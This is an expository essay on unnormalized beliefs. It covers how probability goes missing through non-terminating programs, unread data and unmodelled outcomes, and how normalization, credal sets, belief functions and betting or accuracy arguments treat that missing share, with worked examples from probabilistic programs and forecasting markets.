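# Unnormalized beliefs: how reasoners should treat undefined, non-terminating and unmodelled outcomes

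## Where missing probability comes from and where it can be put

In probability theory, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Andrey Kolmogorov built this rule into the standard axioms, which give the impossible event probability zero and the certain event probability one. Under the axioms, when two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Quite a few theories relax these conditions. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, traces these theories back to the interval probabilities that John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921.

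A reasoner (a person, statistical model, idealized agent or piece of software) has unnormalized beliefs if its probabilities for the outcomes it can name add up to less than one. The missing probability is one minus their total. The reasoner can discard it, treat it as ignorance or assign it to a separate outcome, and these choices lead to different beliefs and actions.

The problem arises in a small program that draws a random digit from 0 to 9. If the digit is 0, 1 or 2, the program prints 1 and stops. If it is 3 or 4, the program prints 0 and stops. Otherwise, it loops forever. So the program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.5.

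The probabilities of the two printable results correctly add up to 0.5. They form a sub-distribution, which assigns non-negative probabilities to separate outcomes with a total of at most one. Computer scientists use sub-distributions routinely. *Elton* (2026), a paper on reasoning about programs that make random choices, uses them because such programs might not terminate. Icard (2017), in *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination*, likewise interprets the shortfall from one as the probability that the program doesn't halt.

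Many programs and predictors emit a stream of symbols and not a single answer, and for them the bookkeeping runs over beginnings. A semimeasure $\sigma$ gives every finite beginning $x$ a probability, subject to

$$\sigma(x) \ge \sum_a \sigma(xa),$$

where $xa$ is $x$ followed by one more symbol $a$. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at $x$. With equality everywhere, and a probability of one for the empty beginning, $\sigma$ is a measure. There is a helpful picture in *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013): one unit of flow enters a branching tree at the root, each node passes some of it on to its branches, and some may leak away. In the example 0.3 flows to the branch "1", 0.2 flows to the branch "0", and 0.5 leaks out at the root, before any symbol has appeared.

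The program stops after one digit, so on a stream the remaining probability is lost too, 0.3 at "1" and 0.2 at "0". A semimeasure on streams records only that no further symbol came. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a machine produces loss whether it halts or loops in silence. When the example has to serve as a stream, the program should follow its first digit with endless zeros, so that the 0.5 at the root is the only loss.

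### Three sources

Half the runs of the program described produce no digit. The 0.3 for "prints 1" is exact, and someone who has read the code is uncertain only about how the draw will go, so the missing probability is a property of the program.

Now change the story. The program always prints a digit, but half of the printouts go into a shredder before anyone reads them. Of all runs, 0.3 visibly show a 1, 0.2 visibly show a 0, and 0.5 are unread. The numbers are the same as before, but every run now has a digit, and "how often does it print 1?" has a true answer that the reader does not know. Economists meet this constantly in surveys that some people do not answer. The law of total probability gives

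$$P(1) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + q \times 0.5,$$

where 0.6 is the share of 1s among the printouts that survived and $q$ is their share among the shredded ones. Nothing in the data constrains $q$, so $P(1)$ can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, an interval exactly as wide as the missing share. The term for such limits in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) is worst-case bounds: the widest range that fits the data, free of assumptions.

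More runs do not narrow the interval, because a bigger sample brings more shredded printouts along with the readable ones. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses missing data to illustrate an identification problem, which is one that would remain even with an infinite sample. Getting a single number requires an assumption, usually that the data are "missing at random", meaning that whether a printout survives has nothing to do with the digit on it. Then $q$ is also 0.6, and so is the answer. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out.

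In a further variant, the program prints "7" in the remaining half of the runs, but the reasoner's frame, the set of outcomes its model includes, contains only 0 and 1. Those runs have a definite outcome that may matter a great deal, but the model has no term for it. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, describes an agent in this position, which lists the possible worlds it can conceive of but omits some because its understanding is limited. It cannot state a belief about any particular world it has never thought of. The missing probability is also harder to determine in this case. One can read the 0.5 off the code of the looping program, or count the shredded printouts, but a model that lacks the outcome "7" does not by itself supply a probability for "something else".

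The reason probability is missing determines which estimates are wrong and whether the gap can be closed. For the looping program, any estimate above 0.3 for "prints 1" is wrong. For the shredded printouts, 0.3 is only a lower bound, and reporting it as the probability is no better justified than reporting 0.8. In the "7" case, 0.3 is right for "prints 1", but a reasoner who plans only for 0 and 1 is unprepared for what happens half the time. Better record-keeping would preserve the printouts, and a longer list of outcomes would include the 7, but neither would help with the looping program, because its looping runs have no digit to record.

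Probability is also lost, harmlessly, when a program discards runs that contradict the evidence. Languages for writing probabilistic programs usually have a command for this. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) assigns the discarded runs to a special failure state, separate from the probability lost through non-termination. The separation is useful because rescaling after discarding runs is ordinary conditioning, which a computer can do by running the program repeatedly and discarding the failures. That procedure gets stuck on the looping program. Half the time it hangs on the first run, and on average it collects one result before it hangs.

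### Four places to put the 0.5

The most familiar method is normalization, which divides the probability of each named outcome by their total. "Prints 1" becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and "prints 0" becomes 0.4. For programs, the new number is exactly the probability of the output given that the program terminates, as *A Type Theory for Probabilistic and Bayesian Reasoning* (2015) explains. The probability of termination must be above zero, and in that paper's system the programmer has to prove this before normalizing. For streams, a version named after Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, repeats the division at every symbol. Normalization keeps the ratio of 3 to 2 but discards how much probability was missing. A program that printed 1 with probability 0.003 and 0 with probability 0.002, and otherwise hung, would also normalize to 0.6 and 0.4.

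A reasoner can instead assign the missing 0.5 to an explicit outcome. Meulemans and colleagues do this by adding a symbol, ⊥, outside the ordinary alphabet, to represent "no output". This gives an ordinary probability distribution over 1, 0 and ⊥, so "prints 1" stays at 0.3 and "does not print 1" gets 0.7.

Treating the 0.5 as ignorance means assigning it to the set {0, 1} as a whole, with no opinion on how it divides. The result is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the reasoner treats as admissible. Here it contains every distribution over 0 and 1 that gives at least 0.3 to 1 and at least 0.2 to 0. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For "prints 1", the lower probability is 0.3 and the upper is 0.8, because every distribution in the set gives at least 0.2 to 0. Wyeth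 and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose this reading for semimeasures. They admit every distribution that results from dividing the lost probability among the possible continuations.

This placement gives "prints some digit" probability one, because every member of the credal set is a complete distribution over 0 and 1. The reasoner is certain that a digit comes out, though it doesn't know which. If it is also unsure whether a digit will come out, it has to spread the 0.5 over {0, 1, no output}. The interval for "prints 1" is still 0.3 to 0.8, but the interval for "prints some digit" is now 0.5 to 1.

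The last and strangest option is to put the missing probability on the empty set, as Smets allows. A belief function assigns mass to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. The belief in an event is the total mass of the non-empty sets inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. With 0.5 on {0, 1}, belief and plausibility reproduce the interval from 0.3 to 0.8. Mass on the empty set doesn't count towards belief, because it does not support 1 over 0, or towards plausibility, because the empty set overlaps nothing. If the 0.5 goes there, the lower and upper values for "prints 1" are both 0.3. Smets interprets empty-set mass as conflict in the evidence, or as belief that would have gone to worlds the agent never conceived.

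| Where the 0.5 goes | "prints 1" | "prints 0" | "prints some digit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (normalization) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| An added outcome, "no output" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The set {0, 1}, as ignorance | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1 |
| The empty set | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Adding an outcome and putting mass on the empty set give the same row of numbers, but they are different proposals. The added outcome, "no output", is an event that the reasoner can condition on or assign a loss to, whereas empty-set mass belongs to no event. Inside the frame, the only alternative to 1 is 0, so "not 1" gets 0.2 under the empty-set proposal and 0.7 with the added outcome. The two values of 0.3 are also not lower and upper probabilities in the credal sense. No distribution over 0 and 1 gives exactly 0.3 to 1 and 0.2 to 0, so the corresponding credal set is empty. *The Transferable Belief Model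 and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) states explicitly that the transferable belief model, Smets's framework, "is not an upper and lower probabilities model".

The endpoints of the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 can also be read as exact probabilities of two different events, with no ignorance involved. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the probability that a program terminates with a given result from the probability that it either has that result or never terminates. For "prints 1", these are 0.3 and 0.8.

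Different placements of the missing probability still give different answers after conditioning on evidence. Jansen and colleagues analyse a program that runs forever with probability 1/2. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin twice and discards the run if neither toss is heads. Finished runs that are not discarded have a total probability of 3/8, including 2/8 for runs where the last toss is heads. Endless runs have probability 4/8. Normalization counts only the finished runs that are not discarded, so the probability that the last toss was heads is 2/3. Adding an outcome for endless runs keeps them in the total as cases without heads, which gives 2/7. The top of the ignorance interval counts them as heads, which gives 6/7. Jansen and colleagues choose 2/7 for their own semantics, and observe that the rule behind 2/3 makes sense only for programs that terminate with probability one.

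### What a deadline changes

If the program prints a digit, that settles whether it prints, but no amount of waiting without output can show that it never will. Someone who cannot read the code and can only run it gets estimates that rise toward 0.3 from below, and cannot tell how far below it they still are.

A deadline removes this difficulty. Anyone with a clock can check whether a run has halted by time T, and the probabilities of "1 by T", "0 by T" and "nothing by T" sum to one. But the deadline changes the question, and the answer now depends on T. Suppose that a tenth of the runs that would eventually print need longer than T. The probabilities become 0.27 for "1 by T", 0.18 for "0 by T" and 0.55 for "nothing by T", which includes both endless runs and slow ones.

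Icard describes a program in which a simulated hare, leaping at random, chases a tortoise that moves at a steady pace. The program ends when the hare catches up, which happens with probability one. About three quarters of the runs finish within 100 steps, but about 0.01 per cent are still going at a cap of ten million. If the tortoise is very slightly faster, the program may never end, but under the cap the two versions are almost impossible to tell apart. Icard concludes that, for practical purposes, never halting is no worse than halting after an inordinate time. That seems right for anyone who needs an answer by a certain date, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the program would eventually do. It also doesn't address the other two sources of missing probability, which are results that can't be read, such as a shredded printout, and outcomes outside the frame, such as a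 7.

### The question for the evidence

Improper priors and bare weights fall outside the subject. Statisticians sometimes start from an improper prior, such as one that gives every whole number the same weight. Its total is infinite, so there is no shortfall to place and no finite total to divide by. Bare weights, such as odds of 3 to 2, have a finite total, but that total carries no information, so normalizing them loses nothing. Normalizing causes trouble only when the total, such as 0.5, carries information.

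If a reasoner knows why probability is missing, a reasonable first guess is to add an outcome for runs that never end, use an interval for results that nobody saw, assign mass to the empty set for whatever lies outside the frame, and normalize only where the gap has nothing to do with the result. But the reasoner often does not know the source. Wyeth and Hutter describe the same semimeasure loss as the end of the sequence (for an agent, its death), as ignorance about how the sequence continues, and as a defect that normalization might repair. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a chance of death, and they see no canonical way to redistribute it. Choosing between these readings requires something outside the formalism. The oldest candidate is to consider a bet and ask what a ticket on "prints 1" should pay if the screen stays blank.

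## Betting arguments: what a wager pays when there is no outcome

A bet turns a degree of belief into a price. If a ticket pays 1 euro when some event happens and nothing otherwise, someone who thinks the event 30 per cent likely should regard 0.30 euros as a fair price and be equally willing to buy or sell at it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such tickets in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms. Their argument is named after the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

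Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015), in *Coherence in the aggregate*, present de Finetti's version as a game. A bookmaker publishes a price $\beta_i$ for each event $e_i$. A gambler then picks a stake $\sigma_i$ for each event. Stakes can be negative, so the gambler can make the bookmaker buy as well as sell. The bookmaker ends up with

$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(\beta_i - V(e_i)),$$

where $V(e_i)$ is 1 if the event turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. The prices are coherent if no choice of stakes makes this balance negative in every possible case. De Finetti proved that the coherent prices are exactly those that agree with some probability function.

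Suppose a program always prints a 0 or a 1, and the bookmaker charges 0.3 for a ticket on "prints 1" and 0.2 for a ticket on "prints 0". The gambler buys both tickets for 0.5 and collects 1 whichever digit appears. So for this program the two prices must add up to 1, though the argument does not determine whether to raise them to 0.6 and 0.4 or to some other pair.

One easily missed premise of the argument is that $V$ settles every event as true or false. The gambler's plan therefore fails for the looping program, which prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise hangs. Half the time neither digit appears, and the rules of the bet then determine what the tickets pay.

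### Four ways to settle a blank screen

Let $k$ be what a ticket on "prints 1" pays if the screen stays blank. The ticket pays $0.3 + 0.5k$ on average, so that is its fair price. If a blank screen counts as a loss, $k$ is 0 and the price is 0.3. If it counts as a win, $k$ is 1 and the price is 0.8. A bookmaker could also pay half, which makes $k$ 0.5 and the price 0.55.

If the seller refunds the ticket when the program prints nothing, the fair price $p$ satisfies $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$, so it is 0.6. De Finetti used such called-off bets to define conditional probability. The fair price of a bet on $A$ that is called off unless $C$ happens is the probability of $A$ given $C$, and here $C$ is "the program prints something".

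| If the screen stays blank, the ticket | "prints 1" | "prints 0" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| loses | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| pays half | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| refunds the stake | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| wins | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The total of 1.5 in the last row is no mistake, since a blank screen makes both tickets pay.

Normalization gave 0.6 for "prints 1", and the ignorance interval ran from 0.3 to 0.8. These numbers do not conflict as ticket prices, because one reasoner with one set of beliefs would quote 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for three different tickets. So we cannot use a betting argument to decide where the missing probability belongs until we decide which ticket matters.

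The losing rule is also easier to apply in practice. The bookmaker pays when a 1 appears and otherwise does nothing, so anyone who can see the screen can run the bet. Under the other three rules, someone must either establish that the program will never print or set a deadline, which changes what the bet is about.

### A loss that is never certain

Suppose a reasoner normalizes, trades at 0.6 and 0.4 under the losing rule, and buys both tickets for 1 euro. If a digit appears, one ticket pays 1 euro and the reasoner breaks even, but if the screen stays blank, it loses the euro. The reasoner cannot gain from this trade, and with this program it loses half the time.

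This still isn't a Dutch book, because a Dutch book guarantees a loss in every case, and here the reasoner loses nothing in two of the three. The prices pass de Finetti's test because 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for "no output" form a valid probability distribution.

Condemning the prices requires a stronger principle, that a reasoner should never accept bets that might lose and cannot win. A reasoner can satisfy it only by giving every possible outcome a probability above zero. That seems sensible for a program known to hang sometimes, but it can't be required in general, because there are uncountably many infinite strings of 0s and 1s and no distribution gives all of them positive probability. The principle also won't persuade a reasoner who is sincerely certain that the program halts. That reasoner has a false belief about the program but is not inconsistent. A reasoner who knows the program can hang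 and still quotes 0.6 has priced a ticket with no refund as if it were refundable.

### Bets that pay only on what comes to light

With the shredded printouts, every run has a digit but half the digits are unreadable. In 1989 the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray worked out which prices avoid a sure loss when bets pay only on what comes to light. Let $a$ be everything that the two parties eventually learn. A ticket on an event pays if $a$ logically implies the event. Otherwise it pays nothing, even if the event did happen. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023), in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, write the bookmaker's balance as

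$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(\beta_i - C_a(a_i)),$$

where $C_a(a_i)$ is 1 if $a$ implies the event $a_i$ and 0 otherwise. Jaffray's theorem is that prices avoid a sure loss, over every $a$ that is not a contradiction, exactly when some belief function agrees with them.

In the shredder case, bettors can learn that the program printed 1, that it printed 0, or only that it printed one of the two. Suppose a ticket costs 0.3 on "prints 1", 0.2 on "prints 0" and 1 on "prints 1 or 0". A gambler who buys the first two tickets for 0.5 is no longer guaranteed a profit, because both are worthless if the printout is unreadable.

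No cleverer combination works either. If the gambler stakes $s$ on "prints 1" and $t$ on "prints 0", the bookmaker's balance is $-0.7s + 0.2t$ when a 1 comes to light, $0.3s - 0.8t$ when a 0 does, and $0.3s + 0.2t$ when the printout is unreadable. Multiply these by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and add them up, and everything cancels. Three numbers whose weighted sum is zero cannot all be negative. (The third ticket costs 1 and always pays 1, so it changes nothing.)

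The weights in that calculation are the masses of the belief function, and each is the probability of learning exactly that much. As Flaminio and colleagues note, a mass assignment is an ordinary probability distribution over sets of outcomes. The price of 0.3 is therefore the ordinary probability that someone will be able to show that the program printed 1.

The theorem allows more than one way of pricing. With two outcomes, any two non-negative prices that add up to at most 1 pass the test, including 0.6 and 0.4. But it excludes Smets's empty-set mass, because the information revealed is never contradictory and a ticket on the whole frame must cost 1.

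Under Jaffray's rule, the fair price of a ticket on "never prints" is zero for the looping program, even though that event has probability 0.5. However long someone watches a blank screen, they can't rule out that the program will still print 1 or 0, so the ticket never pays. The tickets on the two digits keep their prices of 0.3 and 0.2.

### Buying and selling at different prices

The statistician Peter Walley kept the rules for settling bets but dropped the assumption that a reasoner buys and sells at the same price. Suppose a technician will piece the shredded printouts together tomorrow, so every ticket will be settled as won or lost. A cautious reasoner might pay up to 0.3 today for a ticket on "prints 1", sell it for no less than 0.8, and decline to trade at prices in between. In Walley's theory, the highest buying price is the lower probability and the lowest selling price is the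 upper probability.

When buying and selling prices can differ, avoiding a sure loss is too weak a requirement because, as Corsi and colleagues point out, a reasoner that buys only at 0 and sells only at 1 always meets it. Walley therefore also requires the prices to be consistent with one another. A reasoner that would pay 0.3 for "prints 1" and 0.2 for "prints 0" cannot offer only 0.4 for "prints some digit", because it is already willing to pay 0.5 for the two separate tickets, which together give the same payout. Buying prices that meet this requirement are the lower probabilities of some credal set.

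With exactly two outcomes, Walley's condition and Jaffray's allow the same prices. With three or more outcomes, every belief function is still a lower probability, but some lower probabilities are not belief functions.

In *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2018) treat belief in an event as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket on it, with no obligation to sell at that price. If the person knows only that the outcome lies in some set $S$, a bet's guaranteed payout is the least it pays anywhere in $S$. Kerkvliet and Meester require that if, for every $S$, the guaranteed payouts of one collection of bets add up to at least as much as those of another, the buyer should pay at least as much for the first collection. Walley's coherent prices that also meet this requirement are exactly the belief functions.

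*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2018) describes someone who has no idea which of two outcomes will occur. They would pay 1 for a joint ticket, which pays 1 if either outcome occurs, and nothing for a ticket on just one of them. The classical rule forbids these prices, since the two single tickets together always pay the same as the joint one. But this person knows only that one of the two outcomes will occur, so the joint ticket guarantees them 1 and a single ticket guarantees them nothing.

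The same reasoning sets a price for bets with any payouts:

$$\text{price}(X) = \sum_S m(S)\,\min_{\omega \in S} X(\omega),$$

where $m(S)$ is the mass on the set $S$. This is the Choquet integral, an average in which each piece of unallocated mass counts at its worst value. A ticket that pays 10 for a 1 and 4 for a 0 is worth $0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5.8$ in the shredder case. Normalization would value it at 7.6.

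It is less clear whether everyone ought to meet the extra condition. Kerkvliet and Meester give an example of prices that satisfy Walley's requirements but break their own rule. Those prices could come from a reasoner who doesn't know which of two machines is running. One machine draws 1 or 2 with equal chances, and the other draws 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances. For each ticket, the reasoner offers the lower of the two probabilities. It pays 1/2 for "2, 3 or 4" and 1/4 for "2", a total of 3/4. It pays 1/2 each for "2 or 3" and "2 or 4", a total of 1, even though the first pair guarantees at least as much as the second in every state of knowledge.

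This reasoner has made no obvious mistake. It sets its prices directly from two candidate distributions and ordinary caution. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, likewise considers belief functions too narrow to represent some common types of uncertainty. Kerkvliet and Meester concede that any requirement beyond avoiding guaranteed losses is debatable, but they defend belief functions on the practical ground that they are easier to construct and use. Their theorem gives belief functions a clear meaning in terms of prices, but the case for requiring reasoners to use them is weak.

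### "No outcome" as a truth value

Philosophers met the same problem in sentences that seem neither true nor false. The standard example is calling a colour patch red when it is on the border between red and orange. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, builds on work by the logician Jeff Paris to extend the betting argument to such sentences. Williams gives each truth status a "pragmatic load" between 0 and 1, the amount in euros that a 1-euro bet on a sentence with that status ought to pay. Truth has load 1 and falsehood has load 0. The load of the third status depends on the logic. It is 0 in Kleene's three-valued logic, 1 in the "logic of paradox", which lets a sentence be both true and false, and 1/2 in a symmetric logic where the status means "half-true".

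Paris showed that degrees of belief avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are weighted averages of the possible truth values. If "prints 1" has the third status whenever the screen stays blank, the three logics yield 0.3, 0.8 and 0.55, which are the table's prices for tickets that then lose, win and pay half. None of the three corresponds to the refunded ticket, because a refund depends on what the ticket cost and so is not a fixed number. Williams mentions cancelling the bet as an option that falls outside the theorem.

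A second argument involves no money. It measures the inaccuracy of a belief by its distance from the number that an all-knowing agent would assign, which Williams calls the "cognitive load". If someone's beliefs are not weighted averages of the possible truth values, some other set of beliefs is closer to the truth in every possible case. *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls* (Bradley 2017) explains that the two arguments extend so readily because they show only that beliefs should lie "in between" the possible truth values, whatever those values are.

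The accuracy argument can be applied to a reasoner who has beliefs of 0.3 in "prints 1" and 0.2 in "prints 0", with inaccuracy measured by squared distance from the truth values. If the program always prints, the inaccuracy is $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.53$ when it prints 1 and 0.73 when it prints 0. Beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate in both cases, with scores of 0.405 and 0.605. The normalized beliefs, 0.6 and 0.4, are also more accurate in both cases, though only by 0.72 to 0.73 when the program prints 0. The argument therefore supports making the beliefs sum to 1, but does not favour normalization as the way to do it. If the program sometimes hangs, and both claims count as 0 when it does, then 0.3 and 0.2 are a weighted average of the possible truth values, and no other pair is more accurate in every case.

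Supervaluationism fits the unreadable printouts better. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of settling what is open. So "it printed 1 or it printed 0" is true of a shredded printout, even though each half is neither true nor false (a truth-value gap). With a load of 1 for truth and 0 for everything else, the weighted averages are again the belief functions. Belief in the disjunction can then be 1 while belief in the two halves is 0.3 and 0.2.

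Williams notes that the two kinds of load should agree. If half-belief in a half-true sentence is the accurate attitude, but bets on half-true sentences pay nothing, a perfectly accurate person can still be open to a Dutch book. The theorems don't guarantee that the loads agree, or determine what either should be for a blank screen.

Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that proving that certain axioms describe the weighted averages is a logical result and does not show that a rational person must obey them. The Dutch book argument is meant to show this, but it assumes that a person whose degree of belief in a sentence is 1/3 regards a third of the prize as a fair price for a bet on it. This makes sense with two truth values, because the expected profit at that price is zero, but with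 three the degree of belief alone does not determine the expected profit.

A reasoner's probability that a program prints 1 does not determine the value of a ticket that also pays if the program hangs. Suppose the ticket pays 1 if the program prints 1, 0.5 if it hangs and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner gives "prints 1" a probability of 0.3. If the reasoner is certain that the program won't hang, the ticket is worth 0.3 to it. If it gives hanging a probability of 0.5, the ticket is worth 0.55, and it is not making a mistake by refusing to sell at 0.3.

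Gil Sanchez and colleagues repair the argument by splitting each degree of belief into several numbers, one for each truth value. These numbers and the payouts determine the fair price. They also consider bets that a sentence has one particular truth value, which are always either won or lost. These bets reveal faults that the combined price hides. In one of their examples, a person gives 3/4 to "$x$ is true" but only 1/2 to "'$x$ or not $x$' is true". Buying a ticket on the first and selling one on the second loses money in every case. If half-truth counts for half, both $x$ and "$x$ or not $x$" have a combined value of 3/4, so the combined prices don't reveal the fault.

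Their repair for missing probability is, in effect, to give "no output" its own number. That seems to be the best lesson of the betting literature for programs that may hang. A reasoner can price the ticket under every rule in the table with the three numbers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, but only under the refund rule with 0.6 and 0.4.

### Annulled questions

Forecasting sites sometimes have to settle a question that has no clear answer, because its wording is ambiguous or the source it relies on has stopped publishing. Metaculus, which scores forecasts, has long left annulled questions out of its scores. On Manifold, a market that mostly uses play money, resolving a question as "N/A" undoes the trades. Polymarket, which uses real money, has had a 50–50 resolution for markets whose outcome cannot be determined, in which a share on either side pays half of what a winning share would.

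Leaving an unresolved question out of the scores has the same effect as refunding a bet. A common scoring rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability placed on what happened. Under this rule, a forecast of $q$ that the looping program "prints 1" has an expected score of $0.3 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1-q)$, because the half of cases that are annulled add nothing. This is highest at $q = 0.6$, so an honest forecaster reports the probability of "yes" given that the question resolves. Under a 50–50 rule the best price is 0.55, and a price near one half could mean an even chance, a near-certain failure to resolve, or some mixture.

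The gap does most harm when the event itself makes annulment more likely. Suppose traders bet on whether a country's official inflation figure will exceed 20 per cent next year. There is a 20 per cent chance of a published figure above that level, a 40 per cent chance of one below it, and a 40 per cent chance that the statistics office stops publishing, which it would do only if inflation were above 20 per cent. If bets are refunded when no figure is published, the fair price of "yes" is 0.2/0.6, or about 33 per cent, but the chance that inflation exceeds 20 per cent is 60 per cent. Even if every trader were well informed, the price would mislead anyone who read it as the chance of high inflation. A second question, on whether the first will be annulled, would reveal the 40 per cent chance of annulment but not the reason for it.

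## Proofs about programs: how probability is lost to runs that never finish

A bettor can price tickets on the looping program because its code is short enough that the three probabilities, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, can be read from it. No method produces such probabilities for all programs, and the obstacle is the probability that a run never finishes.

### Adding up the finished runs

Take a program whose only source of randomness is a fair coin. Any run that finishes has used a finite string of flips, and a particular string of $n$ flips has probability $2^{-n}$. The probability that the program outputs $w$ is therefore

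$$\mu(w) = \sum_v 2^{-|v|},$$

where $v$ ranges over the strings of flips that make the program stop with output $w$, and $|v|$ is the length of $v$. No such string is the beginning of another, because the program has already stopped by then, so the probabilities of all the outputs add up to at most one and form a sub-distribution.

We can estimate $\mu(w)$ by running the program for $n$ steps on every string of up to $n$ flips and adding up the probabilities of the strings that led to $w$. As $n$ increases, the estimate approaches $\mu(w)$ from below, but the procedure gives no bound on the remaining error. A function that an algorithm can approximate in this way is called lower semicomputable.

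No procedure can supply the missing upper limit for every program. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, use a construction that shows why. It turns a program $Q$ with no coin flips into a new program that flips a coin once. On heads, the new program outputs 1 immediately, and on tails it runs $Q$ first and then outputs 1. It therefore outputs 1 with probability 1 if $Q$ halts, and with probability 1/2 if $Q$ doesn't. An algorithm that approximated this probability from above would eventually report a value below 1 whenever $Q$ runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

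The difficulty arises when the amount of missing probability is unknown. If the probabilities are known to add up to one, we can approximate the total for all the other outputs from below and subtract it from one, which approximates $\mu(w)$ from above. The same method works for the looping program, where the missing probability is known to be 0.5 and we subtract from the remaining 0.5.

### Every such sub-distribution has a program

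So every program that can flip a coin produces a lower semicomputable sub-distribution. Icard gives a short proof of the converse, that every lower semicomputable sub-distribution comes from some such program.

Suppose an algorithm lists rising lower estimates for the probability of each output. The program uses these estimates to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, starting at the left. Whenever the estimate for an output rises, it labels the next slice, which is as wide as the increase, with that output. Meanwhile, the program flips its coin to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and each flip halves the range in which the number can lie. As soon as that range fits inside a single slice, the program prints the slice's label and stops.

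For example, the algorithm might report 0.2 for "1", then 0.2 for "0", and then raise "1" to 0.3. The slice from 0 to 0.2 gets the label "1", the one from 0.2 to 0.4 gets "0", and the one from 0.4 to 0.5 gets "1". The program prints 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the random number is above 0.5, the program waits forever for a slice that contains it, and can't determine at any stage whether one will still arrive.

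A similar theorem holds for machines that read an endless sequence of coin flips and write their output one symbol at a time. The probability that such a machine's output starts with $x$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure that gives the empty string probability one arises from some such machine. *Randomness and Semimeasures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2017) credits the theorem to Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin.

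The theorem lets us list all of these semimeasures, because we can list all the machines. Mixing them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on yields a universal semimeasure, which is also lower semicomputable. For each semimeasure on the list, there is a fixed fraction such that the mixture gives every beginning at least that fraction of the probability the semimeasure gives it. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of this kind. We can't make a comparable list of exactly the programs that finish with probability one, so a learner that wants all of those programs among its hypotheses must also accept some that lose probability.

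### Why a learner cannot filter out the endless programs

A program terminates almost surely if it finishes with probability one. It may still have endless runs, but together those runs have probability zero. For example, a program that flips a coin until it gets heads will run forever if every flip is tails.

If an ordinary program halts on a given input, we can confirm it by running the program and waiting, but waiting can't confirm that a probabilistic program terminates almost surely, meaning with probability one. Kaminski and Katoen prove this by building, from any ordinary program $Q$, a program that flips a coin until it lands heads, counts the tails, and runs $Q$ on the input with that number. Every input has some chance of coming up, so the new program terminates almost surely exactly when $Q$ halts on every one of its infinitely many inputs. Checking a single probabilistic program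 on a single input is therefore as hard as checking an ordinary program on all inputs. Even an oracle that decided ordinary halting would not be enough. With it, we could eventually detect any program that terminates with probability less than one, but we would still have no general way to confirm that a program terminates with probability one.

A learner could avoid the problem by using a restricted language, for example one in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. Icard, who studies models of human cognition, thinks this gives up too much, and the main example is the tortoise and hare program. The tortoise starts 5 units ahead and moves 1 unit per step. At each step the hare stays put with probability 3/4, and otherwise leaps a random distance between 1 and 7 units. The average leap is 4 units, so the hare also covers 1 unit per step on average. The tortoise's lead is therefore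 a random walk with no trend, which eventually falls to zero with probability one.

If the tortoise moves slightly more than 1 unit per step, or the hare's longest leap is slightly shorter than 7, the lead grows on average and there is a positive probability that the hare never catches up. It is hard to imagine a useful language with loops and arithmetic that could express the original program but neither variant.

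In Icard's simulations of the original program, about 75 per cent of runs finished within 100 steps and about 0.01 per cent were still going at ten million. These figures don't quite fit together. For a walk with no trend, the chance of still being unfinished after $n$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if a quarter of the runs are unfinished at 100 steps, about 0.08 per cent should be unfinished at ten million. The higher figure helps Icard's argument, because it makes runs that never end harder to detect. If the tortoise moves 1.00001 units per step, the usual approximation for walks with a slight drift implies that roughly 0.003 per cent of runs never end, and these would be hard to distinguish from the far more numerous slow runs that the cap also stops.

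Almost-sure termination also does not guarantee a finite expected running time. The original program's expected running time is infinite, and the simulated runs averaged tens of thousands of steps only because of the cap.

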